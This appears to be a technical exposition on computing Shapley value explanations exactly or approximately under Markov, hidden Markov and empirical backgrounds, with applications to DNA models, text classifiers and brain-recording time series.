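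The clauses must be disjoint because the automaton adds their values. The formula $x_1\vee x_2$ gives the patterns 1? and ?1, so the input 11, which matches both, would score 2. Rewriting the formula as 1? and 01 fixes this, but for larger formulas this can produce exponentially many clauses. Marzouk and de la Higuera note that for formulas with overlapping clauses, exact Shapley values are intractable even when the features are independent.

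A decision tree always gives a disjoint formula, with one clause for each path to a leaf that returns 1, since every case reaches exactly one leaf. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025), a paper on interventional values, uses the same path-by-path conversion. If the leaves return other numbers, multiplying each path's start vector by its leaf's output gives the right automaton. Because Shapley values are linear in the model, the method also works for a sum of trees, such as a boosted ensemble.

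For the earlier tree that returns 1 only when $x_1=x_2=1$, the formula is the single pattern 11. Two features always form a Markov chain, so the method gives the exact observational values, 0.275 for each feature. Unlike with path-dependent TreeSHAP, the result doesn't depend on the order of the splits, because the method uses only the function the tree computes. The automaton must still read the features in the order in which they form a Markov chain, which may differ from the order of the splits.

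With more features, the method is exact for the chain but not necessarily for the data, because an analyst who fits a Markov chain to the rows replaces the rows' distribution with a simpler one. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict Van den Broeck and colleagues' hardness result for the rows themselves. The alphabet must also be finite, so the analyst has to divide numerical features such as income into ranges. The ranges must then form a Markov chain, which they may not do even if the original numbers do.

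### Zero probabilities and longer memory

The assumption that all the chain's probabilities are positive ensures that the algorithm never divides by zero. Strictly, it excludes Janzing's example, in which the two features are always equal. But to explain one sequence, it is enough that the chain can produce that sequence. The sequence matches each of its own patterns, so each pattern is at least as probable as the sequence, and none of the divisions the calculation needs is by zero.

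Marzouk and de la Higuera claim, without proof, that the algorithm extends to chains with slightly longer memory, such as short n-gram models, which predict each symbol from the previous $n-1$ symbols. Holes make this extension harder than it sounds.

Suppose the first two symbols are fair coin flips. Each later symbol is 1 with probability 0.9 if exactly one of the two before it is 1, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. Let the third symbol be 1, and leave the second and fourth unknown. The fifth symbol is then 1 with probability 0.756 if the first symbol is 0, and 0.244 if the first symbol is 1, because the first symbol affects the second, which affects the fourth, which affects the fifth.

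In a chain with one symbol of memory, the known third symbol would have made the first irrelevant. Here, two neighbouring known symbols are needed to make the earlier ones irrelevant. If every other symbol in a pattern is a hole, all the earlier known symbols can matter, so an automaton that tracks only the last one or two known symbols can't compute $1/P(p)$. Tracking all of them could bring back the exponential number of states that the Markov assumption avoided.

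## Hidden Markov backgrounds: where exact computation stops

A hidden Markov model generates a sequence of visible symbols from an unseen state. The state follows a Markov chain and emits a symbol at random at each position. Like a Markov chain with a longer memory, the model lets earlier known symbols affect later ones, but it needs only a few parameters.

Suppose a hidden Markov model has two states, A and B. The first state is equally likely to be either, and each later state is the same as the one before it with probability 0.9. State A emits a 1 with probability 0.8, and state B with probability 0.2. If the second symbol is 1, the third is 1 with probability 0.70 when the first symbol was 1, and 0.54 when it was 0. These probabilities would be equal if the symbols themselves formed a Markov chain. They differ here because the first symbol gives evidence about the hidden state beyond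 what the second gives.

Written as a weighted automaton, the model has one matrix for each symbol:

$$B_0=\begin{pmatrix}0.18&0.02\\0.08&0.72\end{pmatrix},\qquad B_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.72&0.08\\0.02&0.18\end{pmatrix}.$$

With start vector $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and an end vector of ones, the sequence 11 has probability 0.322.

### What the hidden state can stand for

Marzouk and colleagues show that hidden Markov models include the simpler backgrounds as special cases. They let the model's matrices differ between positions so that each position can stand for a different feature.

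- For independent features, one hidden state is enough, with its own emission probabilities at each position.
- For a Markov chain, the hidden state is the current symbol, and it always emits itself.
- For the rows of a dataset, the hidden state is the list of values read so far. In the ten rows used earlier to illustrate Kernel SHAP, five start with 1, and four of those continue with another 1. The model therefore produces $(1,1)$ with probability $\tfrac5{10}\cdot\tfrac45=\tfrac4{10}$, its share of the rows.
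- For naive Bayes, the hidden state never changes. The model draws an unseen class at the start, and the features are independent given that class. Fever and cough would fit this pattern if they were independent among people with flu and also among people without it.

A dataset is a naive Bayes distribution with one class per row, because the row number fixes every feature. Hardness results for datasets therefore carry over to naive Bayes, provided the number of classes can grow with the number of rows.

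### A model that returns one feature

Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that observational Shapley values are hard to compute under naive Bayes, even if the model only returns one feature, $x_0$. In their main proof, $x_0$ is the class itself. In a variant, the class is unseen and $x_0$ is an exact copy of it. Every feature is 0 or 1, and the explained input is all ones.

Like the proof for logistic regression, this one tests whether a list of whole numbers $k_1,\dots,k_n$, with total $2c$, can be divided equally. It chooses the probabilities so that $x_0=1$ is very unlikely at first, and learning that $x_i=1$ multiplies its odds by $e^{mk_i}$, for some large $m$. Once the features in $S$ are known, the odds are

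$$\exp\Bigl[m\Bigl(\sum_{i\in S}k_i-c-\tfrac12\Bigr)\Bigr].$$

The value $v(S)$ is therefore almost 1 if the numbers in $S$ add up to more than half the total, and almost 0 otherwise. Adding $x_0$ always raises the value to 1, so $\phi_0$ is 1 minus a weighted average of $v(S)$ over the coalitions without $x_0$.

As before, either $S$ or its complement sums to more than half the total, unless the two sums are equal. Both sets have the same Shapley weight, so $\phi_0$ is almost exactly 1/2 if no equal division exists, and higher if one does. The list 1, 1, 4 gives 1/2, while 1, 2, 3 gives 7/12 because $3=1+2$. An algorithm that could tell whether $\phi_0$ exceeds 1/2 by more than the small approximation error could therefore solve the division problem, which is NP-hard.

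The construction is compact only if the probabilities are in logarithmic form, since writing out $e^{mk}$ takes a number of digits proportional to $k$. It also proves NP-hardness, not #P-hardness. Marzouk and colleagues cite the 2022 journal version, by Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, for #P-hardness under naive Bayes, but that version also states NP-hardness. Their conclusion that computing observational values is #P-hard under hidden Markov models is still right, because it follows from the #P-hardness result for datasets, which are hidden Markov models.

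These results concern exact values, and the proof can depend on tiny differences. If 40 numbers have only one equal division, into two groups of 20, that division raises $\phi_0$ by less than one part in a trillion. Approximation is much easier. For a weighted automaton and a hidden Markov background, computing the observational value of any one coalition takes only a few matrix products, but the exact calculation is hard because it adds up exponentially many of these values. If the output is between 0 and 1, averaging a feature's contribution over 10,000 random orders gives a standard error of at most 0.01.

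### Averages without division

Observational values are hard because of the division by the probability of the known symbols. For a Markov chain, that probability is a product with one factor per gap, and so is its reciprocal. Under naive Bayes it is a sum over classes,

$$P(x_S)=\sum_c P(c)\prod_{i\in S}P(x_i\mid c),$$

and the reciprocal of a sum doesn't generally split into factors. The interventional expectation never needs this probability. It keeps every background sequence, whether or not it matches the known symbols, and overwrites the known positions.

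At the AISTATS conference in 2025, Marzouk and colleagues presented a proof that interventional and baseline values take polynomial time for weighted automata under hidden Markov backgrounds. Their algorithm combines the model and the background with an automaton that checks splices and another that weights coalitions. A polynomial can do the same bookkeeping more briefly. Let $A_\sigma$ be the model's matrices, $B_\sigma$ the background's, and $w_j$ the explained symbol at position $j$. Form

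$$M_j(z)=\sum_\sigma A_\sigma\otimes B_\sigma+z\,A_{w_j}\otimes\sum_\sigma B_\sigma.$$

The first term covers an absent symbol, where the model reads whatever the background emits, and the second covers a known symbol, where the model reads $w_j$ whatever the background emits. Multiplying $M_1(z)\cdots M_n(z)$ between the combined start and end vectors gives a polynomial in $z$ whose coefficient of $z^m$ is the total value of all coalitions with $m$ known symbols.

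The polynomial is $0.1636+0.6636z+0.5z^2$ for the detector of alternating sequences, the input 111 and the two-state background above. To explain one symbol, we repeat the calculation with that symbol always known and with it always absent, then apply the Shapley weights to the differences.

| | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ | $\phi_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.007 | −0.178 | 0.007 |
| Observational | −0.010 | −0.143 | −0.010 |

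The outer symbols get opposite signs under the two expectations, so the interventional values can't replace the observational ones for someone who wants to know what each symbol reveals about the output, even though they are easier to compute. In the naive Bayes proof, the interventional values need no algorithm, because $x_0$ gets its value minus its average and every other feature gets zero. They are easy to compute because they ignore what the other features reveal about the class, which is what an observational explanation should measure.

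The polynomial-time result also covers decision trees, regression ensembles that sum trees, and linear regression, because these models all convert to weighted automata. For baseline values, the background is a hidden Markov model that always emits the reference input. The theorem adds little for linear regression, since $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$ already gives the interventional values from the feature means alone. It is more useful for trees, because an analyst can use the hidden Markov model as the background and avoid the sampling error of a finite set of rows.

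Marzouk and colleagues prove that averages of these values over all explained cases can also be computed in polynomial time. Such averages can be uninformative because positive and negative values cancel. Interventional averages always sum to zero across features, and in a linear model each one is zero. Frye and colleagues' global values avoided this cancellation by explaining the probability of each case's true label.

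### Sums and votes

The next table combines the 2025 results, the 2024 algorithm for Markov chains, and the results of Van den Broeck and colleagues. "Hard" means at least NP-hard. Baseline values don't depend on the distribution, so their entries are the same in every column.

| Model | Value function | Independent | Empirical | Markov | Hidden Markov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted automata, decision trees, regression ensembles, linear regression | Baseline, interventional | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
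| The same models | Observational | Polynomial | #P-hard | Polynomial | #P-hard |
| Classification ensembles | All three | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Sigmoid neural networks | All three | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard |

Because the Shapley value is linear, an algorithm can explain a sum of trees one tree at a time. A random forest that averages its trees' probabilities is such a sum, up to a constant factor, and belongs to the easy group. A forest that returns the class with the most votes is a classification ensemble and belongs to the hard group. Its output is not a sum over trees, so the algorithm cannot explain each tree separately and add the results.

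Marzouk and colleagues use logical formulas to prove that even baseline Shapley values are hard to compute for majority votes of trees. Take the two-clause formula "$a$ or $b$, and not both". Add a switch feature $s$ and build one tree per clause that votes 1 if the clause is true and $s=1$. A third tree always votes 0, so a majority needs both clauses to be true. Let the explained input be all ones and the baseline all zeros, so each coalition of $a$ and $b$ sets its members to 1 and the rest to 0. The coalitions $\{a\}$ and $\{b\}$ satisfy the formula, which gives $s$ a value of 1/3. In general, $s$ has a positive value exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula, and deciding whether one exists is NP-hard for formulas with three terms per clause.

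Exact computation is easier with few trees. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) shows that, when features are independent, exact Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time for any fixed number of trees, though the exponent may grow with that number. It also gives a hardness proof as evidence that this growth is unavoidable. A simple method goes through every choice of one leaf per tree. With 32 leaves per tree, that is 32,768 combinations for three trees and about $10^{15}$ for ten.

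For neural networks, the hardness proof for baseline values uses weighted voting. A neuron can add up its inputs' weighted votes and give a high output if the total reaches a quota. Deciding whether a given voter can ever change the result is hard, and computing the voter's Shapley value would settle it, because that value is nonzero exactly when the voter can change the result.

Interventional Shapley values are hard to compute for recurrent networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers by zero, even when the features are independent. Suppose such a network accepts or rejects each sequence. The sum of its interventional values gives its average output, which is zero only if it rejects everything. Marzouk and colleagues build networks that accept a string only if it differs from every string on a list in at most $k$ places. Deciding whether any such string exists is NP-hard.

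### Tensor trains and narrow networks

A tensor is an array with any number of indices. The outputs of a model with 30 binary features form a tensor with about a billion entries, one per input. A tensor train stores this tensor as a chain of 30 small arrays, each with one matrix for each value of its feature. Multiplying the matrices that match an input's feature values, in order, gives the model's output, as in a weighted automaton whose matrices vary by position. With $5\times5$ matrices, the chain needs at most 1,500 numbers.

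*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk et al., October 2025) proves that if the model and the background are both tensor trains, a tensor train can also represent the interventional Shapley values for all inputs. The background can be any distribution in the table or a Born machine, a model from quantum physics that gets probabilities by squaring the output of a tensor network.

Matrix multiplications can be done faster in parallel. A single processor might multiply 1,024 matrices one after another. Many processors can multiply neighbouring pairs at the same time, leaving 512 matrices, then 256, and finish in ten rounds. Each multiplication also splits into parallel steps. Marzouk and colleagues prove that, with polynomially many processors, the total time is polylogarithmic, growing with the square of the logarithm of the problem size. The result extends to decision trees, regression ensembles,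 linear models and linear recurrent networks.

The number of processors needed is polynomial but can still be large. The matrices that weight coalitions can have $n^2$ rows, or 10,000 for 100 features. If the model's and background's matrices have 10 rows each, the combined matrices have a million rows, though many of the entries are zero. The chain structure is also essential, because computing interventional values is #P-hard if the connections between the arrays can form any network.

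Tensor trains also show which binarised neural networks are easy to explain. In these networks, every weight and activation is −1 or +1, and a neuron fires when at least $R$ of its inputs have the right sign. A network with one hidden layer is hard to explain because it can encode a logical formula, with one hidden neuron per clause and an output neuron that fires only if all the hidden neurons do. Limiting the depth doesn't make these networks easy to explain, since a longer formula can be encoded with a wider layer.

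Limiting the network's width makes exact computation easier. An algorithm can read the inputs one at a time and keep a count for each neuron in the first layer. With $W$ neurons that each need $R$ matching inputs, there are about $R^W$ combinations of counts. For $R=10$, that is 1,000 combinations with three neurons and $10^{20}$ with twenty. Extra layers add only a polynomial factor. For a fixed width, the total work is polynomial because $R$ can't usefully exceed the number of inputs. If $R$ is also bounded, the polynomial's exponent no longer grows with the width, but the method is still practical only for very narrow networks.

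All these tensor-network results are for interventional values. Marzouk and colleagues say they are analysing the complexity of a widely used method, not defending its axioms. Their proofs are not a reason to prefer interventional values for the leukaemia genes, where the biologist wanted to know which genes carry information about the response.

### Products, surrogates and feature order

Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, compute baseline and interventional values for models built from products. In the simplest case, each known feature multiplies the coalition's value by a factor $u_j$, and an absent feature leaves it unchanged. Then

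$$\phi_i=(u_i-1)\int_0^1\prod_{j\ne i}(1-t+tu_j)\,dt.$$

For a given $t$, the product is the average value of a coalition that includes each of the other features with probability $t$. With factors 2 and 3, the Shapley values are 2 and 3, which sum to $2\cdot3-1=5$. The integrand is a polynomial, so a weighted sum of its values at $\lceil d/2\rceil$ well-chosen points gives the integral exactly. For a survival model with 396,065 features, one exact explanation took about five minutes on a graphics processor. Allowing an error of $10^{-6}$ cut this to 0.36 seconds. This tolerance applies only to the error in the integral, not to errors from rounding or the choice of background rows.

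The method works for logistic regression if the output is the odds, because the odds are a product of one factor per feature. On the log-odds scale the linear formula is enough, but on the probability scale computing exact Shapley values is #P-hard even with independent features. The output scale can therefore determine whether exact computation is feasible, although all three scales rank people by risk in the same order.

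Another approach replaces the model's coalition values with a simpler function. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) fits a tensor network to a model's outputs with some inputs masked, then computes the network's Shapley values exactly. These values are also exact for the original model if the network matches it on all $2^n$ coalitions. If the network matches it only on a sample of them, the error depends on the fit.

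*Cut Rank of Coalitional Value Tensors Counts Cross-Cut Harsanyi Interactions* (2026) helps explain when a small tensor train can represent the coalition values. If we cut the chain of features in two, the interactions between the two sides determine, to within two, the matrix size needed at the cut. With no interactions across the cut, two rows are enough. For example, if feature 1 interacts only with feature 51, feature 2 only with feature 52, and so on up to feature 100, a cut in the middle separates all 50 pairs. Placing each feature next to its partner leaves at most one pair across any cut, so the same coalition values need much smaller matrices.

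## DNA, text and time series: backgrounds used in practice

The exact algorithms in the last two sections work for weighted automata, decision trees and other models with a suitable structure. Most models that read DNA, text or medical recordings are neural networks without that structure, so people approximate the Shapley values or compute something simpler. Either way, they have to fill in the absent positions. For DNA, the usual background is close to a Markov chain.

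### Shuffling a DNA sequence

DNA is a string of the letters A, C, G and T. Proteins that regulate genes attach to short patterns in it, called motifs, such as GATTA. To find out which letters led a network to predict such an attachment, a biologist needs a background that resembles DNA but lacks the motif.

A dinucleotide shuffle reorders a sequence while keeping the count of every pair of neighbouring letters. The string ACGATTA contains the pairs AC, CG, GA, AT, TT and TA. The only other string that starts with A and has the same pairs is ATTACGA, which does not contain GATTA. An ordinary shuffle of the letters could also produce AAACGTT, which contains the new pair AA.

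An analyst also uses pair counts to fit a Markov chain with a single transition matrix, so the two strings give the same matrix, in which T follows A with probability 1/2. The fitted chain, started at A, generates each string with probability 1/16. Any chain with a single transition matrix gives all the dinucleotide shuffles of a sequence the same probability, so a random shuffle is a draw from the chain, given the first letter and the pair counts. If the pair counts aren't fixed, the chain can generate strings with different counts. For example, it generates ACGACGA, which isn't a shuffle of the original, with probability 1/4.

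A program that picks unused pairs at random can get stuck. If it goes from A to T and straight back to A, it can never return to T to use the pair TT. The Euler algorithm, which *uShuffle* traces to Altschul and Erickson, avoids this by first choosing the last pair it will use to leave each letter. Here the last pair used to leave T has to be TA. The uShuffle program can also preserve the counts of triplets or longer blocks, which corresponds to a chain with a longer memory.

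### DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP

Two related methods use these shuffles. The first is DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje designed for neural networks (*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, 2017). It runs the network on the input being explained and on a reference input, then passes the difference in output back through the layers to the input features. At a unit that transforms a single number, it multiplies by the ratio of the change in output to the change in input, instead of the slope that gradient methods use. The features' contributions add up to the difference between the two outputs.

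Suppose a network adds two signals and caps the sum at 1, and both signals equal 1. The output's slope is zero, and removing either signal leaves the output at 1, so methods that use slopes or remove one signal at a time give both signals no credit. Compared with a reference of zeros, the sum rises by 2 and the output by 1, a ratio of 1/2. Each signal therefore gets a credit of 1/2, which is also its baseline Shapley value.

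DeepLIFT doesn't always match the Shapley values. If a network returns the smaller of two signals, 3 and 1, the baseline Shapley values against zero are 1/2 each, but DeepLIFT's ratio rule gives 0 to the first signal and 1 to the second. Its other rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative changes separately and gives the equal split. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm* (2019) compares DeepLIFT and other methods on 50 DNA sequences of 200 letters, using about 800,000 rounds of sampling per sequence to approximate the true Shapley values. A mix of DeepLIFT's two rules came closest to these values among the methods that pass a signal backwards, and only sampling methods and the paper's own algorithm did better.

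The second method, DeepSHAP, averages DeepLIFT's results over many references. Chen, Lundberg and Lee justify this by the fact that interventional values are averages of baseline values. An earlier version used the average input as its only reference. Networks usually take each DNA letter as four numbers, a 1 for the letter present and three 0s, so an average input might have 0.3 for A, 0.2 for C, 0.2 for G and 0.3 for T at every position, which no real sequence has.

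Although the shuffles behave like draws from a Markov chain, the values that DeepSHAP approximates are interventional. Suppose only the C in ACGATTA is known. Under the fitted chain, the letter after C is always G, so the observational expectation puts a G in the third position. The interventional expectation takes the other six letters from a shuffle such as ATTACGA, which has the same pair counts as the original. Splicing in the C gives ACTACGA, which contains CT, a pair found in neither string.

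Each sequence also gets its own reference group, made from its own letters. If a model returns the share of letters that are G or C, every shuffle gets the same output as the original, so the attributions sum to zero even when that share is unusually high. Shuffles help explain why one arrangement scores higher than others of the same pairs, but they hide the effect of overall composition, which a reference group of real sequences could reveal.

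### Zeros, letter frequencies or shuffles

Shuffling is common but not universal. SHAP's *DeepExplainer Genomics Example* makes 100 dinucleotide shuffles of each explained sequence. So does *Predictive design of tissue-specific mammalian enhancers that function in vivo*, a study of DNA that switches genes on in mouse embryos. The *deep_lift_shap* function in tangermeme, a Python library for DNA models, makes 20 shuffles by default, and *MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon* reports using the same number. *Regression convolutional neural network models implicate peripheral immune regulatory variants*, an Alzheimer's study, instead uses a single all-zero reference, which stands for an unknown letter at every position.

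With a single shuffle, a letter gets an attribution of exactly zero whenever the shuffle has the same letter at that position. If the four letters are equally common, this happens at about a quarter of the positions. With 20 independent shuffles, the chance that all of them match at a given position is less than one in a trillion.

Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2022), in *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models*, compared the main choices of background. They took 400-letter stretches of DNA that are accessible to proteins in one of five human cell types. They shuffled each stretch, then restored the motifs found by standard software to their original places, so they knew which positions should matter. For each cell type, they trained two networks to distinguish these sequences from similar ones derived from DNA accessible only in other cell types.

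They then used DeepLIFT to explain 10,000 sequences per cell type and measured how well the attributions ranked motif positions above the rest. Multiple dinucleotide shuffles consistently worked better as references than all zeros or average letter frequencies. More shuffles helped, but the gains tapered off after 20. The choice of reference mattered more than the choice between DeepLIFT's rules.

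The simulation favoured shuffled references, however. Everything outside the motifs was itself a dinucleotide shuffle, so the references differed from the explained sequences mainly by lacking the motifs. Real DNA has other structure that shuffling destroys, and the simulation didn't test whether attributions to that structure would be right. The networks may also have ignored some of the motifs, in which case a faithful explanation would have scored lower for attributing nothing to them.

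Prakash and colleagues also tested Integrated Gradients, which averages the network's slopes along a straight line from the reference to the input. It sometimes did worse than multiplying the slope at the input by the input. Halfway along the line, a position can be half A and half T, a mixture the network was never trained on. On such mixtures, the network's output sometimes moved further from its value for the real sequence. A realistic reference therefore doesn't keep a method on-distribution if the method also evaluates the network at points between the reference and the input.

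Shuffling can also break the link between DNA and other measurements. *Epigenetic conditioning improves sequence-based modeling of gene regulation across cell types* describes a model that takes as input both the letters and their methylation, a chemical mark found mostly where G follows C. A dinucleotide shuffle keeps the number of CG pairs but moves them. The marks therefore no longer lined up with the letters, and the attributions had spikes that were probably spurious. The researchers solved this by first explaining the letters while carrying the methylation levels over to the new CG positions, then keeping the letters fixed and explaining the methylation against a uniform background level of 0.95.

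The review *Deep Learning and Explainable AI* (2025) finds no consensus on how to choose a reference for DNA. According to tangermeme's *Tutorial A3*, the ideal reference is a biologically plausible sequence for which the model doesn't predict the activity in question. Its author doubts that anyone knows which reference is best, partly because there is no clear way to evaluate them. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that users ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" This is Merrick and Taly's contrastive question again, and the answer may vary by study.

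### Removing words from a sentence

The simplest way to remove a word from a sentence is to replace it with a fixed placeholder, such as the padding that fills out short inputs. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, show how this can go wrong. A classifier gave the review "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with padding lowered this to 0.890. The comma's score, which is the drop in base-2 log-odds, is therefore 2.5, although the comma hardly affects the meaning. Replacing it with the word "a" gives a probability of 0.977 and a score of only 0.13. The padding seems to have lowered the probability because it made the sentence strange.

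They propose averaging over replacements that a language model considers likely. If $x_{-i}$ is the sentence without word $i$, the expected output is

$$v(N\setminus\{i\})=\sum_{w}f(w,x_{-i})\,p(w\mid x_{-i}),$$

where $w$ runs over the possible replacements. The probabilities come from BERT, a language model trained to guess hidden words from the words on both sides. Its vocabulary has more than 30,000 entries, so the method skips those with a probability below 1 in 100,000. The score of word $i$ is the log odds of the original prediction minus the log odds of this average.

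The average is an observational expectation, but the score isn't a Shapley value. Apart from the change to log odds, it is only the marginal contribution a word makes when it is added last. A word that the classifier ignores therefore gets zero, as it would under the interventional expectation. But words with overlapping meanings can all get too little credit. In "the film was dull and boring", BERT will probably replace either adjective with another negative word, so neither gets much credit, even if together they determine the prediction. Shapley values would also include the cases where both words are absent.

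Kim and colleagues compared the method against placeholders on movie reviews. They replaced up to 20% of the words, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and measured the area under the curve of the classifier's remaining confidence, where a lower value is better.

| Test | Padding | Unknown-word symbol | BERT replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve, 700 sentences | 0.528 | 0.517 | 0.497 |
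| Average score of neutral words, 500 explanations | 0.175 | not reported | 0.053 |
| Share of positive words in the top ten, 100 sentences | 0.64 | not reported | 0.72 |

The first test favours the BERT method, because the test also uses BERT to replace words, and even so the difference is small. The second is more persuasive, because people labelled the neutral words without reference to any explanation method. But these labels record what a word means to a reader, and a poor classifier might actually depend on neutral words. Kim and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier on the reviews, which were right 73% to 86% of the time.

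Missing words would be harder to predict if the method were extended to Shapley values. Kim and colleagues stop after removing 20% of the words because BERT is trained with only a small part of each text hidden, so its predictions may get worse when more is missing. In a 20-word sentence, 80% of the weight in the Shapley formula falls on steps that start with more than a fifth of the words absent. When only two or three words are known, the language model has to generate most of the sentence, and the explanation depends heavily on the words it generates.

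Another option is to train the classifier on sentences with random words replaced by placeholders, so that the masked sentences used in the explanation resemble its training data. This needs no language model, but the explanation then describes the retrained classifier.

### Counting only the orders that respect time

A language model uses the words on both sides of a gap. In a time series, people often want to know what each observation added to those before it. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2020), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, allow this by changing the weights on the orders in which features arrive. If $w(\pi)$ is the weight of order $\pi$, and the weights sum to 1, then

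$$\phi_i^{(w)}=\sum_\pi w(\pi)\bigl[v(P_i^\pi\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^\pi)\bigr],$$

where $P_i^\pi$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in that order. Equal weights give ordinary Shapley values. Other weights keep the efficiency, linearity and dummy properties but generally break symmetry.

If the weights allow only orders that respect time, just one order remains, and the value of step $t$ is

$$\phi_t=v(\{1,\dots,t\})-v(\{1,\dots,t-1\}).$$

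With the observational expectation, this is the change in the expected output when observation $t$ arrives. In the earlier three-symbol example, the chance of an alternating sequence is 0.01 before any symbol is known. A first 1 leaves it at 0.01, a second 1 lowers it to 0, and a third leaves it at 0. The time-ordered values of 111 are therefore 0, −0.01 and 0, while the ordinary observational values are −0.0013, −0.0074 and −0.0013.

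Adding steps in time order also simplifies the background. Every absent step then comes after the known ones, so no gap has known values on both sides, and a model that forecasts the future from the past is enough. DynSHAP fills each gap using only the interval before it. This distorts ordinary Shapley values, but it would be correct for time-ordered values if the forecasts were accurate.

Frye, Rowat and Feige applied the idea to one-second recordings of the brain's electrical activity, each with 178 time steps. They trained a recurrent network to recognise recordings made during epileptic seizures, then computed global Shapley values, which divide the network's accuracy among the time steps. The ordinary values varied less than tenfold over the recording, while the time-ordered values fell about a hundredfold after the first 25 steps.

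The result shows that about 25 steps, or 0.14 seconds, contain most of the information the network uses. It doesn't mean that seizures are easier to see at the start of a recording, because each recording is an arbitrary second from a much longer stretch of activity, and its last 25 steps should be about as informative as its first 25. Adding the steps in reverse order would probably have concentrated the credit at the end. The ordinary values also used the interventional expectation, while the time-ordered ones used the observational, so some of the difference between them may come from the background and not from the order.

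For a better check, they trained a separate classifier for each time step, using only the data up to that step. The running total of the time-ordered values closely matched the accuracy of these classifiers. Someone deciding how long a recording needs to be could therefore use the time-ordered values of one network instead of training 178 classifiers.

The same weights can express other kinds of order. Frye, Rowat and Feige simulated two datasets of college admissions. In the first, 62% of men and 38% of women got in, only because more women applied to the more competitive department. In the second, unrecorded referrals also favoured men, and the rates were 64% and 36%. Although the rates were similar, when the researchers added department before gender, gender's global value was zero in the first dataset and clearly positive in the second. This test requires someone to decide beforehand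 that choice of department is an acceptable reason for a difference in admission rates.

### Where the exact algorithms could be used

The DNA, text and brain-recording studies described here approximate Shapley values by sampling or by passing signals back through a network. None uses the exact algorithms for Markov backgrounds.

Some simpler sequence models can already be explained exactly. For example, a weighted automaton with six states can count how often GATTA occurs in a sequence. A biologist could explain that count exactly, using a Markov chain fitted to the genome as the background instead of sampling shuffled sequences, and could choose either the interventional or the observational expectation.

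Time-ordered values are even easier to compute because they use a single order, which leaves only $n+1$ coalitions to evaluate for a sequence of $n$ symbols. For a weighted automaton, the value of each coalition is quick to compute. Exact computation therefore takes polynomial time even with a hidden Markov background, for which ordinary observational values are #P-hard.
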